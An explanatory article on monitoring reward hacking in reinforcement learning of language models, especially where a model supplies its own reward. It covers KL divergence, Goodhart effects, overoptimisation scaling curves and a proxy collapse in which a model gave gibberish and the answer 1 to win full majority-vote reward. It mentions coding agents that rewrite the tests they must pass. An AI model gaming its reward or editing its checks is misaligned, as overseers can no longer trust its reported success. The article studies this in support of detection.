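# Detecting Reward Hacking When a Model Supplies Its Own Reward: Proxy Reward, Verified Outcomes and KL Divergence

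## Proxy rewards, verified outcomes and KL divergence

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises the score it is trained to maximise in ways that do not help, or that harm, the goal behind the score. Developers train on a score because the goal itself, such as a sound proof or a useful reply, is usually too laborious or too vague to measure at every step. Training can therefore raise the score without advancing the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing video game that spun in circles collecting bonus items while ignoring the race track.

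Reward hacking is older than language models, but the problem is more acute when a language model supplies the score itself. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists several such scores: agreement among the model's own sampled answers, the model's certainty, and entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. With these scores, nobody has to write an answer key, but the reward curve alone cannot show whether the answers are right. Anyone monitoring such a run therefore needs other measures. The two main ones are KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model from a fixed starting point, and results checked independently of the reward.

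### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every possible answer. If it is asked the same question a hundred times, it may give one answer sixty times and another forty. Reinforcement learning changes how often the model gives each answer.

In each round, the training program draws a prompt from a dataset and samples several answers from the model. A scorer gives each answer a number. The program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. The next round samples from the adjusted model, and training often continues for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

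Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts reinforcement learning on language models with its classic use, in which a program learns to play a game or steer a robot from scratch. A language model starts out competent, so training can damage abilities it already has. The score also usually applies to the whole answer. If a solution contains a false step but still ends on the right number, the update makes that step more likely along with the rest.

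GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and rates each answer relative to the rest of its group, as Rahman, Shen and colleagues describe in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). If two answers out of eight score 1 and six score 0, the two gain probability and the six lose it. The update doesn't depend on what the score means, so a scorer that counted exclamation marks would produce the same update as one that checked answers against a key if both gave the same scores.

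### The terms, with everyday examples

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In Lambert's thermostat example, the policy might be to switch the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise, and the thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a language model, the policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input.

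The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises in place of the real goal. Skalse and colleagues give the example of some universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. For language models, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. It can also come from another AI system acting as judge, or from a program that checks answers.

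Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the checking program's output is also a proxy, even though developers call it a "verifiable reward". A program that checks only the final answer scores a lucky guess the same as a valid derivation.

A *verified outcome* is a measure of success that does not depend on the proxy reward and is not used in training. If a driving school uses the number of lessons completed as a proxy for skill, the verified outcome is the road test, which an outside examiner conducts. Rahman and colleagues measured accuracy on benchmark problems held out from training, such as the mathematics set MATH-500, averaging over sixteen sampled answers per problem. Independent checks can also test the proxy reward itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tracked how often the labels a model produced for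 its own training matched the true ones. Both kinds of check are useful only while they stay outside the reward, because a test that developers train on becomes another proxy.

A *self-defined objective* is a proxy reward that comes from the model under training, through its confidence, its own judgement or tests, or agreement among its answers. It is like a pupil marking her own homework without an answer key. Her marks may be honest and fairly accurate, but she will give full marks every time to a wrong answer she firmly believes. When the live model does the scoring, each update changes the scoring as well as the answers, so a higher score late in the run may reflect better answers or more lenient scoring.

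The *reference policy* is a fixed earlier version of the model, used as the baseline for measuring change. Lambert notes that developers most often use the model from just after instruction tuning, the earlier stage that teaches it to answer questions, though they can also use a checkpoint from a previous round of reinforcement learning.

### Defining reward hacking against a reference

Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the model may really have improved at what the proxy measures, on new prompts as well as old, but the proxy measures something different from the goal. Testing on new prompts with the same proxy will therefore not expose reward hacking.

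Reward hacking has proved hard to define exactly. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy and a true reward (the goal, written as a score) "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

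Hardly any proxy passes this test, which checks whether the proxy *could* mislead training. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose among actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards passes only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. This is a useful warning to designers, but it gives little help to someone judging a particular run, since practically every run would fail.

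Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, identify two things that a workable definition has to settle. It must say what makes a score a reasonable proxy to begin with. Suppose developers trained a model on the exact negative of the true reward: the true reward would fall, but it would be odd to call this hacking, because the score never resembled the goal. The definition must also say how bad a result has to be. Few proxies lead to the best possible policy, and a model that ends up mediocre has not necessarily hacked anything. Both questions need a baseline, and the reference policy provides one. (The paper's term is "base policy"; Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the same work, says "reference policy".)

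Their definition has two conditions:

1. Over the outputs that the reference policy produces, the proxy reward correlates positively with the true reward. Outputs that score above average on one tend to score above average on the other.
2. The policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. In symbols, J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R), where J is the average reward R that a policy earns, π is the optimised policy and π_ref is the reference.

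The first condition reflects how people choose proxies. They have some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, and the proxy works within that range. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars mix with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary human driving. But when the self-driving cars were optimised for average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely, which raised the average, while the cars stuck on the ramps never finished their commutes. Human drivers almost never park on a ramp, so ordinary driving would not have revealed the flaw.

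An invented example shows that both conditions can hold at once, the first by a wide margin. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 60% of the time, a plain wrong answer 39% of the time, and a wrong answer padded with confident phrases 1% of the time. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proxy reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a plain wrong answer and 2 for a padded one. Across the reference policy's outputs, the correlation between the two rewards is high, at 0.92, because the padded answer is so rare. But the policy that maximises the proxy gives the padded answer every time, which raises the average proxy reward from 0.62 to 2 and lowers the average true reward from 0.60 to 0.

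*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that this definition is more lenient than the one it replaces. For monitoring, the new definition is arguably too lenient. Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy, climbs to 75% and then falls to 65% while its proxy reward keeps rising. It still beats its reference, so the second condition is not met, even though accuracy has dropped ten points from its peak. A useful monitor would flag the decline at 74%. Such a decline is usually called *overoptimisation*, which means training past the point where further proxy reward lowers the *gold reward*, the score that experimenters treat as the true goal so that they can measure the proxy's error. The choice of reference also matters, because a weak starting model is easy to beat. It seems best to treat a fall below the reference as the clear case of reward hacking,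 and to treat declines well before that point as warnings.

### KL divergence

The reference policy has a second use, which is to show how far training has moved the model. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average log-ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, taken over the trained policy's outputs:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

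The sum runs over every possible output y to a given prompt. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Take a question with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. After training, the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. Answer A has become 1.5 times as likely, and B a quarter as likely, so

KL = 0.9 ln(1.5) + 0.1 ln(0.25) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats.

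Individual terms can be negative, as B's is here, but the total is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match. People in the field often call it "KL distance", but Lambert cautions that this is loose usage because KL divergence lacks the properties of a true distance, such as symmetry. Swapping the two policies in the example changes the result to 0.311 nats.

The order of the policies matters because the first one's probabilities weight the terms of the sum. With the trained policy first, the divergence is large when the model often produces something that the reference rarely would. In the padded-answer case above, the trained policy always gives an answer to which the reference assigned 1%, so the divergence is ln(100), or 4.61 nats. The term for an answer that the trained policy almost never gives is close to zero, however common that answer used to be.

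A real language model has too many possible outputs to sum over, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers. Many also use a *KL penalty* during training, which multiplies the divergence by a coefficient called beta and subtracts the result from the reward. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference, leaving it less room to optimize the proxy reward.

### Two warning signs

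The first warning sign is proxy reward that rises while verified results fall. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a clear example in a model that judged its own work by answering questions about it. Accuracy improved strongly at first. The researchers then deliberately kept training far past the point where accuracy levelled off, and accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions for which the evaluator answered "Yes".

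Rising KL divergence is the other sign. Lambert reports that researchers monitor it closely during training because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. But while the first sign compares a score with the goal, KL divergence measures only how far the model has moved from its reference model, and a model has to move to improve.

In the two-answer example, suppose a self-defined objective rewards the model for giving its own most common answer, which is A both before and after training. The correct answer could be A or B.

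| Correct answer | Share of outputs that earn the reward | KL divergence from the reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% → 90% | 0.226 nats | 60% → 90% |
| B | 60% → 90% | 0.226 nats | 40% → 10% |

Someone monitoring only the reward and the KL divergence could not tell these two runs apart. The accuracy column distinguishes them, but filling it in requires an answer key. A low KL divergence would not have been reassuring either. At 0.226 nats, about a twentieth of the divergence in the padded-answer case, the model lost three-quarters of its right answers where B was correct.

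## Why a rising proxy can stop serving the goal

In the two-answer example, the proxy was wrong from the start whenever B was the correct answer. Higher proxy reward can also come with better answers early in training and worse ones later, even though the scorer has not changed. This is easiest to analyse when the proxy stays fixed throughout training, as with a reward model whose parameters are frozen, because any change in the relationship between proxy reward and answer quality must then come from the policy.

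When optimizing a proxy makes it stop serving the goal, the effect is usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why this happens. The cause matters to someone watching a training run because some causes only make the proxy overstate progress, while others make performance on the goal itself start to fall.

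### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a rising proxy can stop serving the goal. In its basic model, someone who can observe only a proxy for their goal accepts only outcomes whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold means optimising harder.

A *regressional* effect arises whenever the proxy equals the goal plus some error, because selecting for a high proxy value also selects for errors that inflate the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the top of its range.

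An *extremal* effect occurs when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range where the proxy tracks the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop matching storm damage when the damage is worst. The same can happen when someone fits a simple rule to a limited range of data, such as a straight line to part of a curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a version for language models. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any in that data.

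In a *causal* effect, raising the proxy breaks its connection to the goal. A teacher who changes her pupils' grades raises the measure of learning without teaching them anything. Manheim and Garrabrant also give the example of an engineer who uses wind-speed records to choose a site for windmills. If enough windmills are built there, they slow the wind and make the records useless. Answer length can fail in this way too. If informative answers tend to be long, length correlates with quality, but training a policy to write longer answers needn't make them more informative.

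An *adversarial* effect needs a second agent with goals of its own. The standard example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The counterpart in training would be a policy that manipulates its scorer.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the regressional effect doesn't look like what Goodhart had in mind, and that the adversarial category is very broad and refers to agents while the others refer to statistics. The second objection seems fair for monitoring purposes. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that an adversary works by producing one of the other effects, so the label identifies who caused the failure but not what the curves will look like. The first objection is less damaging. Even if the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law proper, a monitor has to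 be able to recognise it, because it is always present and does little harm on its own.

### What noise alone can do

Suppose the proxy score is the goal plus independent noise, and the goal and the noise are each normally distributed with a variance of 1. If an answer scores 2 above average on the proxy, the best estimate is that it is 1 above average on the goal, because the goal and the noise each account for half of the excess on average.

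Gao and colleagues prove the general version. Writing G for the goal, Z for the noise and M = G + Z for the proxy,

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)).

If the goal and the noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half. If the noise has nine times the variance of the goal, the fraction is one tenth, and most of any gain in the proxy is noise. But the fraction is always positive, so the expected goal score always rises with the proxy score, however hard one optimises.

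In the equal-variance case, picking the answer with the highest proxy score from a batch of 10 gives an average of 2.18 on the proxy and 1.09 on the goal. With a batch of 10,000, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. The *reward gap*, which is the proxy reward minus the gold or verified score on a common scale, has grown from 1.09 to 2.72, even though the answers kept improving. A widening reward gap is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself, and someone who knows the two variances can discount the proxy score accordingly.

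Noise of this kind cannot make the goal fall. If the goal does fall, either the noise breaks the assumptions or some other mechanism is at work. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that error with a thicker power-law tail than the goal's can make the two scores move in opposite directions at high scores. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate from data collected beforehand because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

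### The measured curve

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure in detail how proxy and goal diverge in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the gold reward. For each pair of answers, the one this model scored higher was always marked as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout, on a scale where the starting policy averages zero.

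They optimised separately with ordinary reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed these curves:

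- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b sets how strongly it then declines. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't trust it near that point.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence needs no estimation:

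KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking each possible answer by the share u of the model's answers that it beats on the proxy. Keeping the best of n answers multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n u^(n−1). If no two answers tie, averaging the logarithm of that factor over the kept answers gives the formula. The divergence grows slowly with n, from 1.4 nats at n = 10 to 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000.

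Those last two values provided a real test of the best-of-n formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it extrapolated well. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The researchers checked that a fit to the early part of a run extended to the later part, but they had already seen data from that range when they chose the formula.

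### Where the peak lies

In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). Further optimisation lowers it, and at d = a/b it is back to zero. KL divergence is the square of d, so the score returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

The table illustrates this with invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.2. It also assumes that the proxy score rises by a constant 1.5 per unit of d. In the experiments, the proxy scores did eventually grow roughly linearly in d, though Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted them well.

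| KL divergence (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 3 | 4.50 | 1.20 | 3.30 |
| 16 | 4 | 6.00 | 0.80 | 5.20 |
| 25 | 5 | 7.50 | 0.00 | 7.50 |

The gold score peaks at 6.25 nats and is back to its starting value at 25. The curve is nearly flat around the peak, so between 4 and 9 nats the gold score stays within 4% of its maximum while the proxy score rises by half. On a noisy test set, nobody would notice the decline until well after it had begun.

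Best-of-n sampling would hardly get to the dangerous part of this curve, because reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt and reaching 25 nats would take some 200 billion. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This makes d roughly proportional to training time, so a run moves steadily along the curve as it continues.

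The reinforcement learning curve has a different shape. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain runs out at e times that value, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement or damage. A safe limit found with one method is therefore a poor guide to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

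These curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave quite differently. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the answer was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. At n = 100 it was a remark about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold score on this prompt therefore fell and then recovered. It was also higher for the pothole answer than for the sponge, which suggests that the gold model was imperfect too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any further gap between the gold model and what people want.

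### Which mechanism bends the curve

Gao and colleagues use the four Goodhart effects to interpret their constants. Regressional error makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score, so it appears as the difference between the proxy's slope and a. They attribute the decline, which the b term describes, mainly to extremal effects, as the policy moves away from the kind of answer the reward model was trained on. In the table, the regressional and extremal effects each contribute 1.25 to the reward gap at the peak. By 25 nats, the regressional part has doubled to 2.5 and the extremal part has quadrupled to 5.

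This is an interpretation of the curves, not a separate measurement, but the effect of reward-model size is consistent with it. With the policy and the data held constant, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a was good enough for every proxy size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger reward model came from a weaker decline. One would expect this if larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

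More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. New comparisons helped more than repeated ones. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Training four times on the same 2,000 lowered the average only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

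The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a better position and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and its reward gap was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. (Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence either, a result that belongs with the evidence on limiting KL divergence.)

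The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts the effect of replacing the proxy during training. Suppose developers split a run into k equal stages and train a fresh reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the d values of the stages add up, the final gold score rises by b d log k. This gain comes entirely from the b term, so new reward models of the same quality would not reduce regressional error. The gain grows with the logarithm of k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. Later work by Wolf and colleagues, summarised in a 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, is consistent with this prediction. They found that repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

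Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate a scorer, so they did not expect adversarial effects in their data. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do this. Wang and colleagues have since described coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass, and performance on the true goal can decline abruptly in more capable agents. A smooth curve fitted to GPT-3 models is therefore a poor basis for predicting how far a current agent can safely train.

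### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Much of the work since 2022 is about how general the rise and fall is. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for it in methods that have no separate reward model to exploit. These methods, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL constraint. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

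Performance again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With loose constraints, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, did about as well, and that is essentially their best-of-n formula. The rise and fall therefore seems well supported, but the exact shape of the curve is still uncertain.

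Size mattered more here. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This need not contradict the earlier finding about policy size. In these methods the policy is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that reward-model size did matter.

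The cause may also differ. With a fixed reward model, the problem starts when the policy produces answers that the reward model cannot score reliably. Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem in direct methods to data that very different policies can fit equally well. Suppose a dataset contains one vote for answer 1 over answer 2 and one vote the other way, and nobody has rated answer 3. A policy that splits its responses evenly between answers 1 and 2 fits the data perfectly, but so does a policy that always gives answer 3, and the training objective does not favor either one.

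The training statistics were not a useful warning sign either. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in identifying preferred answers had almost no relation to summary quality. For IPO, the relation was weak and disappeared among models of the same size.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

Wang and colleagues propose a single explanation for all of this, the *proxy compression hypothesis*. People judge an answer on many things, including truth, tone and safety. A scorer compresses these into one number, so it gives very different answers the same score. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. Over repeated rounds, the scorer and the policy may also adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots.

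On this basis, the survey sorts reward hacks into levels by what the policy exploits. At lower levels, it exploits surface features such as length, or reasoning shortcuts that the scorer does not distinguish from real work. At higher levels, it exploits weaknesses in the judge or the surrounding environment, as when an agent edits its tests.

It is less clear that the hypothesis predicts anything. Wang and colleagues call the eventual fall in quality a "structural guarantee" when developers optimise compressed objectives, but the Gaussian example is a counterexample. Its proxy also combines two quantities into one, so a good answer with unlucky noise can score the same as a mediocre answer with lucky noise. Yet the goal keeps rising under any amount of optimisation. Losing information makes it possible for a proxy to mislead. Whether the goal falls depends on which information is lost and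 what the policy can do without it, and the hypothesis includes no measure of either.

A testable version of the compression hypothesis might be that a scorer which discards less information allows more optimisation before the gold score peaks. The evidence on that is mixed. Gao and colleagues' larger proxies did hold up better, but they learned from the same labels and still output a single number. The survey reports that reward models that reason before they score did better on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once policies trained against them. Someone defending the hypothesis could attribute the improvement to less compression and the reversal to stronger optimisation, but an explanation that fits both outcomes doesn't predict which will occur. The best-of-n formula was tested at n = 60,000 and could have failed there. The compression hypothesis has not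 had a comparable test, so for now it is more useful as a checklist of places to look for hacking.

Its claim about mutual adaptation also goes beyond what Gao and colleagues' experiments could show, because their reward models never changed during optimisation. The gold score fell even without such adaptation. The scorer and policy can adapt to each other only when the scorer can change during training, as it does when the live model supplies its own reward.

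## What happens when a model supplies its own reward

A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score at step 1 and step 1,000. When the model being trained supplies the score, the reward for the same answer can change from one step to another.

### Majority votes, confidence scores and self-judging

*Majority voting* rewards agreement. For each question, the training program samples n solutions from the current model, extracts the final answer from each and counts how often each answer occurs. Solutions that end on the most common answer score 1, and the others score 0. If a_i is the final answer of solution i, then

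r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and 0 otherwise, where â is the answer a with the largest count Σ_j 1[a_j = a].

The term 1[a_j = a] is 1 when solution j ends with the answer a and 0 otherwise. If eight solutions end with 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9, the five that end with 12 score 1, even if the right answer is 15. The rest of training is the same as it would be with an answer key.

The method relies on the vote being right more often than a single answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for their model on three test sets. A model that solves a problem only 40% of the time will still usually vote for the right answer if its wrong answers are spread over many different values.

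*Confidence rewards* need only one solution. At each position in the text, the model spreads its probability over every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far that spread is from uniform and averages over the T tokens of the solution y to question x:

r(y) = (1/T) Σ_t KL( U ‖ π(· | x, y_<t) ).

Here y_<t is the text before position t, and U gives every token the same probability. This KL divergence has nothing to do with the reference policy, since it compares the current model with a uniform guess. An entropy reward instead penalises the average uncertainty:

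r(y) = −(1/T) Σ_t H_t, where H_t = −Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t) ln π(v | x, y_<t),

and v runs over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, moving from a 50/50 split to 90/10 raises self-certainty from 0 to 0.51 and the entropy reward from −0.69 to −0.33. Neither formula contains anything about which token is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also covers two simpler versions, the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote and the product of their probabilities.

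In *self-judging*, the model writes a solution, then answers a second prompt asking whether the solution is correct, and receives the reward if it answers "yes". This can work when checking is easier than solving. In the arithmetic game Countdown, for instance, the model has to search for a combination of numbers that reaches a target, but it can check a proposed combination with a single calculation.

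### Why the reward moves with the policy

All these rewards depend on the current model, through either its samples or its probabilities. Suppose a solution gives the answer 15 and scores 0 because most of the others gave 12. If later updates make 15 the most common answer, the same text will score 1. Under self-certainty, a solution's reward rises whenever training makes the model more certain of the tokens in it.

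Under majority voting, the average reward is the share of solutions that agree with the vote. It reaches its maximum when all the solutions agree, whether or not their answer is correct. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model could reach this maximum by giving the same response to every question.

They also tested the effect of changing labels by taking the votes once, from the untrained model, and training against those fixed labels. Training became much more stable and the model performed about as well, so continual relabelling seems to cause a good part of the instability.

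### Sharpening on one question

In the two-answer example, the reference policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, so A wins the vote and earns a reward of 1. Suppose training includes a KL penalty with coefficient β. If p is the new probability of A, training maximises p − β KL, and setting the derivative to zero gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ln( 0.6 / 0.4 ) + 1/β.

The best policy therefore multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/β). With β = 0.558 the factor is 6, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 9 and the probability from 60% to 90%. If the reference stays fixed, A stays at 90% however long training continues. But the odds grow sixfold every round if developers reset the reference to the newly trained model after each one.

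| Round | Proxy reward (share of A) | KL divergence from the original model | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.226 nats | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.427 nats | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.491 nats | 99.7% | 0.3% |

As before, neither the proxy reward nor the KL divergence depends on whether A is right. Even if A took all the probability, the divergence would be only ln(1/0.6), or 0.511 nats, because a model that already favours an answer doesn't have to change much to become certain of it.

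This is *sharpening*, which makes a model's likely answers more likely, whether they are right or wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proves that the majority answer's share converges to 1 under majority voting. The proof uses the model at the start of each round as the reference, as the resets in the table do. It also assumes that every update raises the majority answer's share and that the winner of the vote never changes. The last assumption is reasonable only with many samples. With three samples, an answer the model gives 60% of the time loses the vote 35% of the time.

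Sharpening alone does not explain why accuracy would rise and then fall. If A is right on 70 of 100 questions like this one, accuracy starts at 54% and rises to 70% as the model becomes certain of A on all of them. If A is right on only 30, accuracy falls from 46% to 30%. In both cases, it ends at the accuracy of the original majority vote. Majority votes are usually more accurate than single answers, so sharpening should normally make accuracy rise and then level off.

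In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, using majority voting as the reward. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster than in a comparison run that used the true answers, and accuracy levelled off around step 125, after agreement had reached its limit. In their main results, majority voting raised accuracy on the same competition from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training on the true answers to the test problems, which gives a ceiling, raised it to 62.7%.

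Results from training on single problems also fit the sharpening account. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports using an entropy-type reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 problems. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its top answer, but whether that answer was correct didn't change. The top answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

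### A run in which accuracy collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues got a different result when they trained for longer on a larger and harder set of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using majority voting, with 16 questions per step, 32 solutions per question and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Separate runs used 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 from past AIME competitions and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set of mostly competition problems. The verified outcome was accuracy on held-out AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems, averaged over 32 solutions per problem. For each run, they also trained a counterpart on the true answers.

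At their best, all three self-rewarded runs roughly doubled the model's initial accuracy. On MATH and the past AIME problems, they performed about as well as the runs rewarded using true answers. On DAPO, both runs improved together at first, but the self-rewarded run peaked at about 400–600 steps and then declined, while the run using true answers kept improving. The self-rewarded run's peak was about 75% of the other run's final performance.

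As held-out accuracy collapsed, the self-reward and the average KL divergence per token from the original model suddenly jumped. By step 1,200, the model was answering every prompt with a few incoherent tokens and the final answer 1. Its whole response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. All 32 solutions gave the answer 1, so they all earned full reward.

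This was a *proxy collapse*, in which proxy reward stays high or climbs while verified outcomes fall sharply. Some details of the run matter for monitoring:

- At 16 questions per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps. Accuracy therefore peaked while the model was still meeting most problems for the first time, so repeated exposure to the same questions can't have caused the decline. On MATH, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes.
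- The text before the final answer was close to random. The model became less predictable token by token even as its final answers became completely predictable, so low token entropy would have been the wrong thing to look for.
- In the two-answer formula, a KL coefficient of 0.001 multiplies the odds by e^1000. A penalty that small does practically nothing to hold back agreement.

A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the past AIME problems.

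If sharpening alone explained the result, the model would have settled on the answer it initially gave most often to each question. That answer can hardly have been 1 for every problem, so something else must have caused the answer to spread from one question to another.

### How other self-rewards fail

Other self-rewards have the same problem as majority voting. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares five self-rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller general-purpose model, with settings tuned separately for each. Performance rose and then fell with all five, but the failures looked different.

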